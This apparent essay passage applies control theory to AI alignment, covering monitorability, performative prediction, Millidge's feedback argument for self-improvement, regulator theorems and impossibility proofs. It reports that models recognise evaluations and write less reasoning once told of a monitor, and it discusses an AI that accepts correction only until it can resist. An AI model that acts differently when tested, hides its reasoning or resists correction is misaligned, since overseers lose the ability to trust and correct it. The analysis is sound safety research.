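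Measurement can also go wrong if the model works out that it is being measured. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in nearly every run of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

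A model may suspect a test and still behave just as it would in ordinary use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and argues that it matters more than awareness. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for awareness of testing inside Mythos 5.2, and linked that awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, those choices changed. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the bias.

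More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated the work of a research assistant inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. The four models it studied, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not reliably tell the simulation from real use. However, these models are older than Mythos 5.2, so test designers may have to keep improving their simulations as models get better at spotting them.

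### Keeping the sensor out of training

The obvious remedy for the Google accident is to keep some sensors out of training, so that their readings don't affect any attempt's score. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had already described reading a model's written reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile form of oversight, and urged developers to consider how their other decisions might affect it.

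OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that can make a model's written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text, and models with certain architectural changes, were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI acknowledges that these abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

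The British institute's tests support this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI separately found an increase in "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's story, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the written text. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model would need it to evade its monitors.

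Developers can also reintroduce selection by hand if they keep training new models until one passes a sensor's check. Suppose the sensor plays no part in training, catches 90% of unsafe models and never flags a safe one. If 20% of training runs produce an unsafe model, only about 2.4% of the models that pass will be unsafe. If 99% of runs do, about 91% of the models that pass will be unsafe. Keeping a sensor out of training therefore helps much more when training usually produces safe models than when the developer relies on the sensor to find a rare safe one. Even these figures assume that the developer doesn't learn from each failure which changes get past the sensor.

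### Predictions that change their own data

A developer can keep a sensor out of a training run, but people see public predictions and respond to them. Their responses affect traffic, prices and hiring, which changes the data used to train the next model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) describes this feedback mathematically.

Take a bank that forecasts what percentage of its borrowers will default, and charges more interest when the forecast is high. Higher interest pushes more borrowers into default. Let θ(t) be the forecast in round *t*, and suppose that 10% would default if the forecast were zero, plus another ε percentage points for each point of the forecast. If the bank retrains on the latest results each time, then

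θ(t+1) = 10 + ε·θ(t)

With ε = 0.5, the forecasts run 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and approach 20. The distance from 20 halves each time, much as the temperature error shrinks in a stable heating loop. With ε = 1.1, the forecasts run 0, 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 and keep growing until they reach the limit of 100%.

The general theorem concerns *repeated risk minimisation*, in which each new model minimises its average loss (a penalty for errors) on the data that the previous model produced. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

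ε < γ/β

The sensitivity of the data, ε, is the most they can shift per unit of change in the model. The strength of the loss's convexity, γ, is the least its curve can bend, so a higher γ means the loss rises faster as the model moves away from its one best setting. The smoothness of the loss, β, limits how much its slope can change when the model or the data change by one unit. Each retraining step is at most εβ/γ times as large as the one before, so the steps shrink if that number is below 1. For the bank's forecast with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the steps shrink if ε < 1.

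*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if any of the theorem's assumptions fails, nothing guarantees convergence, and *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) adds that ordinary convexity, without the minimum bend, is not enough. Large neural networks generally do not meet the convexity condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that repeated retraining of a language model will converge.

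A stable point is not necessarily a good one. At the bank's stable forecast of 20%, exactly 20% of borrowers default, but half of those defaults happen only because the forecast raised the interest rate. A forecast of zero would also do better on the bank's own measure, average squared error. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the error at 20% is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. With a forecast of zero, 10% of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.10.

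Retraining never finds the better forecast because each round treats the latest data as given. After a forecast of zero, the bank sees 10% default and raises the next forecast to 10%. Perdomo and colleagues identify conditions under which stable points lie close to optimal ones, but someone has to check that those conditions hold, since forecasts can stop changing even when they don't.

Later theory gives more reason to expect convergence. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that some part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a product. Hardt proves that retraining then converges to the direction of this stable signal, however strongly the model influences the rest, if developers regularise the model suitably (roughly, by adding a penalty that keeps its parameters small). Hardt also uses the idea to explain why language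 models can stay stable when trained on model-generated text.

In the bank example, regularisation stabilises the loop but makes the forecast inaccurate. A penalty that halves each new forecast cuts the multiplier from 1.1 to 0.55, and the forecasts settle near 11%, half the actual default rate of about 22% at that point. Hardt's result concerns the signal's direction, which in a model with many inputs means their relative weights, and does not guarantee that its size is right.

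Evidence from deployed language models is less developed than the theory. In 2025, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues studied a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in real conversations with GPT models after new versions came out. The timing fits the loop they propose, but the drops could also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or tasks. To confirm the full loop, researchers would have to show that the users' changed writing then changed a later model.

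## Whether control engineering suits learned and self-improving agents

In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems help build more capable successors, round after round. This loop is meant to change the models, whereas the loop created when a company retrains a model on its users' writing changes the model as a side effect. In February 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that only feedback control is likely to keep recursive self-improvement aligned.

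Millidge imagines a world that builds rockets but has no notion of feedback. Its engineers try to reach Mars by launching at exactly the right angle. Small errors compound, as with Shah's car without sensors, and the rocket misses by millions of kilometres. Physicists there conclude that nobody can ever aim a spacecraft at a planet, which is true if the rocket cannot correct its course. Millidge thinks much pessimism about alignment also ignores feedback, because it assumes that people must give an AI exactly the right values before it starts improving itself and will have no chance to adjust them later.

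With feedback, a roughly correct start and a rough model of how the system behaves can be enough. Millidge attaches several conditions. Developers need sensors that cover most of the ways a model's values could drift, and actuators that reliably push in the right direction, even if nobody can say exactly how far. They also need a defined target and a way to compute the distance from it. Measurement and correction must keep up with each round of improvement, even if that means pausing the AI. The first model must already be fairly well aligned and willing to accept correction, which Millidge thinks may be true of models such as Claude.

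### Replies to the rocket argument

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections, including that nobody understands the dynamics of self-improvement the way rocket engineers understand the physics of flight. Millidge partly concedes this by asking researchers to learn at least the rough dynamics, but holds that a rough idea is enough near a stable point.

How rough it can be depends on delay. Suppose that each round of self-improvement multiplies any deviation from the intended values by *a*, and that developers subtract *K* times the deviation they measure:

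e(t+1) = a·e(t) − K·e(t)

If their measurement is one round old, the last term becomes K·e(t−1). The deviation dies out only for these values of *K*:

| Growth per round without correction | Fresh measurement | Measurement one round old |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (no growth) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| a = 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| a = 2 | 1 to 3 | None |

The top row shows the heating loop with and without its late thermometer. If deviations double each round and the measurement is a round late, no setting of this simple controller works. A better controller could estimate the present deviation from the old measurement and its own recent corrections, but this requires knowing *a*. Not knowing the dynamics is therefore tolerable only when measurements are fresh, which makes the pause between rounds one of the most important parts of Millidge's proposal. Millidge also thinks a general halt to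 AI progress is very unlikely, so the plan depends on developers being willing to pause repeatedly even though they won't stop altogether.

Another reader objected that nobody can reliably measure how far a model is from the target, and that if researchers could, they would simply train the weights towards it and would not need control theory. But the next round of self-improvement may move the model away again, and measuring and retraining it each time is feedback control. The reader is right that a controller can work only as well as its measurements allow, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed. Millidge accepts that alignment needs a computable target and error but doesn't supply them, and people don't fully know what the target is.

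A third reader doubted that an AI's important properties change smoothly. Self-improvement proceeds in finite steps, and a small gain in ability could cross a threshold and change behaviour a great deal. Control theory can handle finite steps, as in the heating loop, but only if their size is limited. Suppose that a deviation above 10 is disastrous and that each correction halves the deviation. If new disturbances add at most 4 per round, the deviation never exceeds 8, but a single jump of 11 is disastrous before any correction can be made. Millidge grants that some errors, such as launching a rocket at the ground, are too large to correct, but also argues that a system that starts in a sensible place will stay in one "almost by induction". That argument fails if a single step can produce an error too large to correct.

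The most serious reply was that Millidge had misread the pessimists. According to the reader who explained this, who did not share their fear, their main worry is that the first AI will already have the wrong goals, rather than that small errors in its values will grow. They fear it will accept correction only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting. The deviation could then stay the same size throughout, while the actuators stop working once the AI is capable enough to resist them.

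Millidge's last condition rules out this case by assumption, because a mostly aligned AI should want to stay aligned and shouldn't mind a pause. The condition is reasonable but hard to check. A weak AI with the wrong goals and a well-aligned one may both accept correction, so developers can't tell them apart by their past cooperation. They would have to use interpretability tools or tests in which resistance appears to benefit the AI, and an AI with the wrong goals could still pass a test it recognised.

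### When improvement feeds on itself

A thermostat uses *negative feedback*, in which the response opposes the change. In *positive feedback* the response adds to it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Self-improvement is positive feedback on ability. If one unit of improvement lets an AI system find *g* further units, and each of those yields *g* more, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

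when *g* is below 1. At *g* = 0.5, the AI's contribution doubles the original improvement. At 0.9 the total is 10 and at 0.95 it is 20, so a small error in estimating *g* can double a forecast. At 1 or above, the total grows without limit for as long as *g* stays there.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar relation in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate of improvement equals the effort, weighted by quality, divided by the system's *recalcitrance*, or how hard it is to improve. If one unit of improvement adds 4 units of research effort and the next requires 8, then *g* is 4/8, or 0.5. If recalcitrance fell to 4, *g* would be 1. Recalcitrance could also rise, as researchers use up the easy ideas or run short of chips for experiments.

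Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. That rate does not measure how much additional research each gain required. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the return on research effort in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their median estimate is that AI software efficiency doubles 1.2 times each time cumulative research effort doubles, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

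A return of 1 is again the line between accelerating and slowing progress. If AI does all the research and its effort grows in step with its software, then at a return of 1.2 each doubling of cumulative research takes about 13% less time than the one before. At a return of 0.4, each doubling takes about 52% more time, so progress continues but slows. The estimate suggests acceleration, but its range is far too wide to settle the matter.

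Evidence from inside the companies is mixed too. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

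Both statements could be true, since AI may be contributing a great deal while research gets harder at about the same rate, leaving the pace unchanged. But they explain recent progress differently, and neither gives a value for *g*. The time between rounds matters for Millidge's proposal as well as the long-run total, because even if *g* is well below 1, a lab that releases models more often has less time to test each one.

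### Simple controllers and capable systems

Millidge expects that people will have to control very capable systems with much less capable ones, and thinks this is far from impossible. A thermostat controls a room's temperature despite being much simpler than the room's air currents, and hunger and thirst guide the behaviour of complex animals fairly well. The animal example is less reassuring, because people fast on principle and drink diet soda, which satisfies a taste for sugar without supplying any.

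W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), used a game to describe a limit on regulators. The game is played on a table in which each row is a disturbance and each column is a response. The regulator detects the disturbance and selects a response, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in a column, so if the regulator always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

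In a table with 12 disturbances as rows and 3 responses as columns, where no outcome repeats within a column, each outcome can appear at most three times. It can therefore cover at most three disturbances, so the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 12/3 = 4. Only a wider range of responses can lower that minimum, a result known as the *law of requisite variety*.

A thermostat can handle countless disturbances by heating or cooling because many of them affect the temperature in the same way, as an open window, a cold night and a faulty door seal do. This does not break Ashby's law of requisite variety, which assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. In a table with 12 disturbances as rows and three responses as columns, allowing each outcome to appear four times in a column instead of once lowers the minimum number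 of distinct outcomes from 4 to 1. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good designs. Ashby said that the law owed nothing to experiment, because it describes which arrangements of a table are possible.

So the law allows a simple controller for a capable AI if the many ways the AI could go wrong have only a few effects to counter. Where stopping is safe, for example, pausing the AI halts both a fraud and a coding error. Repairing the model afterwards takes a greater variety of responses, since the training that fixes one fault may do nothing for the other.

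Conant and Ashby (1970) claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. If so, people might need a model of a superintelligent AI before they could control one.

The proof establishes much less. It shows that the simplest of the best regulators takes one fixed action in each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model. The best regulators are those that minimize the *entropy*, or unpredictability, of the outcome. Suppose that in some state a regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall, so the best regulators never mix actions with different outcomes. If several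 actions lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator always uses one of them.

A thermostat that heats when the room is cold and cools when it is hot fits Conant and Ashby's definition of a model, though it contains no information about walls or windows. They also acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but call these "unnecessarily complex".

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that the original theorem's proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that a regulator which merely copied this state to its output would count as a model. Wentworth then proves a stronger result under stricter conditions. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, and must store early information until later information determines which task it faces, keeping as little as it can. The possible tasks must also be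 varied enough that any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system would change the best decision in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores is equivalent to the full set of probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The theorem covers every such regulator because it permits trivial beliefs. For example, a doorstop can be interpreted as having a single unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable states. Virgo and colleagues conclude that their theorem, unlike Conant and Ashby's, gives designers no reason to start by building a model.

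An overseer who only has to keep an agent within a safe set may therefore need to know very little about the agent. An overseer who wants the best possible decisions on problems nobody can list in advance is closer to Wentworth's case and needs to know far more.

Conant and Ashby also criticise regulation by error in a way that bears on Millidge's rocket. They call it primitive because a regulator that detects a disturbance only through the error can't act until some error has happened. By contrast, a cow's skin senses ice-cold air, and its body produces heat before its blood cools at all. Developers can similarly inspect training data and an agent's plans instead of waiting for harmful behaviour, which matters most when even one error would be unacceptable.

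### Proofs of impossibility

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) cites the good regulator theorem and the law of requisite variety as evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. It argues that successful control requires a model of the system, and that people cannot model a superintelligence. The theorem doesn't support this argument, because it applies only to regulators that are both the best and the simplest possible, and it counts even a thermostat as a model. This objection doesn't answer Yampolskiy's other arguments.

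Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can stop safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and finds a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and drives the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy argues that explicit control is unsafe, that delegated control takes control away from people, and that the two kinds in between guarantee neither safety nor control.

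Yampolskiy adds the paradox that an explicitly controlled AI ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or not. This proves that no machine can obey every possible order, but a machine might still obey the orders people need, such as an order to shut down. Engineers rarely ask for total obedience, and they would consider a car that stops on the shoulder to be under control. Yampolskiy requires complete certainty because the worst case is human extinction, but accepts that people could trade some of an AI's capability for control and get a useful system with limited risk. Most control engineers would accept such a system if they could calculate the limit on its risk.

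A more formal argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), by which no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If safety is a behavioural property that only some programs have, no universal safety checker can exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary programs, but reply that developers can instead assemble a system from parts with proven properties. A neural network with a fixed input size always finishes its calculation, so in principle a developer could check every input, although an input of only 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values. A design that needs less computation uses a judge to check each output and replaces any that fails with one already known to be acceptable.

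That design is logically sound, but somebody has to write the judge, which brings back the problem of the unknown set point. Melo and colleagues also note that running a model in an open-ended loop, as agents do, can destroy the guarantee that it finishes. They would restore the guarantee by making the system reach a final state within a limited number of steps. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

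Self-improvement makes the reply harder to sustain because the certified system changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that a verifier may certify one fixed, finite system. But no general algorithm can determine from that certificate whether the system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe. On this argument, using a second AI as the verifier does not help, because any AI able to audit a general one would be just as hard to verify.

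This again rules out a method that works for every system, but a developer could still build a system that accepts only modifications with a proof of safety attached. Gumbau Mezquita regards such designs as sacrifices because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. Feedback avoids the need for advance proof by testing the system after each change and before release. But Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any limited testing scheme that never rejects correct evidence, some sequence of modifications passes every test while the system is unsafe throughout. This doesn't mean such a sequence is likely, but it becomes much more likely if developers keep retraining until the tests pass.

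### Shaping values instead

Some critics think the emphasis on control is wrong. They say AI companies increasingly treat alignment as monitoring, restricting and patching systems they do not trust, and so treat failures with different causes as if they all came from too little control. The alternative is to give an agent values that lead it to behave well when nobody is watching. If this worked, it would ease the problem of requisite variety, because the agent, rather than its overseers, would produce a suitable response to each new situation.

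The best evidence for this approach comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice differs from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' results on it, but not on separate audits.

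Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's remark is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues. They found that one kind of training carried over and another did not, and the remark suggests that the second outcome is common. Their experiments show more precisely what changed, but they used older models, and the most striking result comes from a single test. Lindsey's remark covers more of Anthropic's work, but it is a summary judgement without a failure rate. Together, they suggest that value training is promising but not yet dependable enough to replace outside checks. The direct training seemed to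 work according to the dilemma test scores, and only the separate audits showed that it had not.
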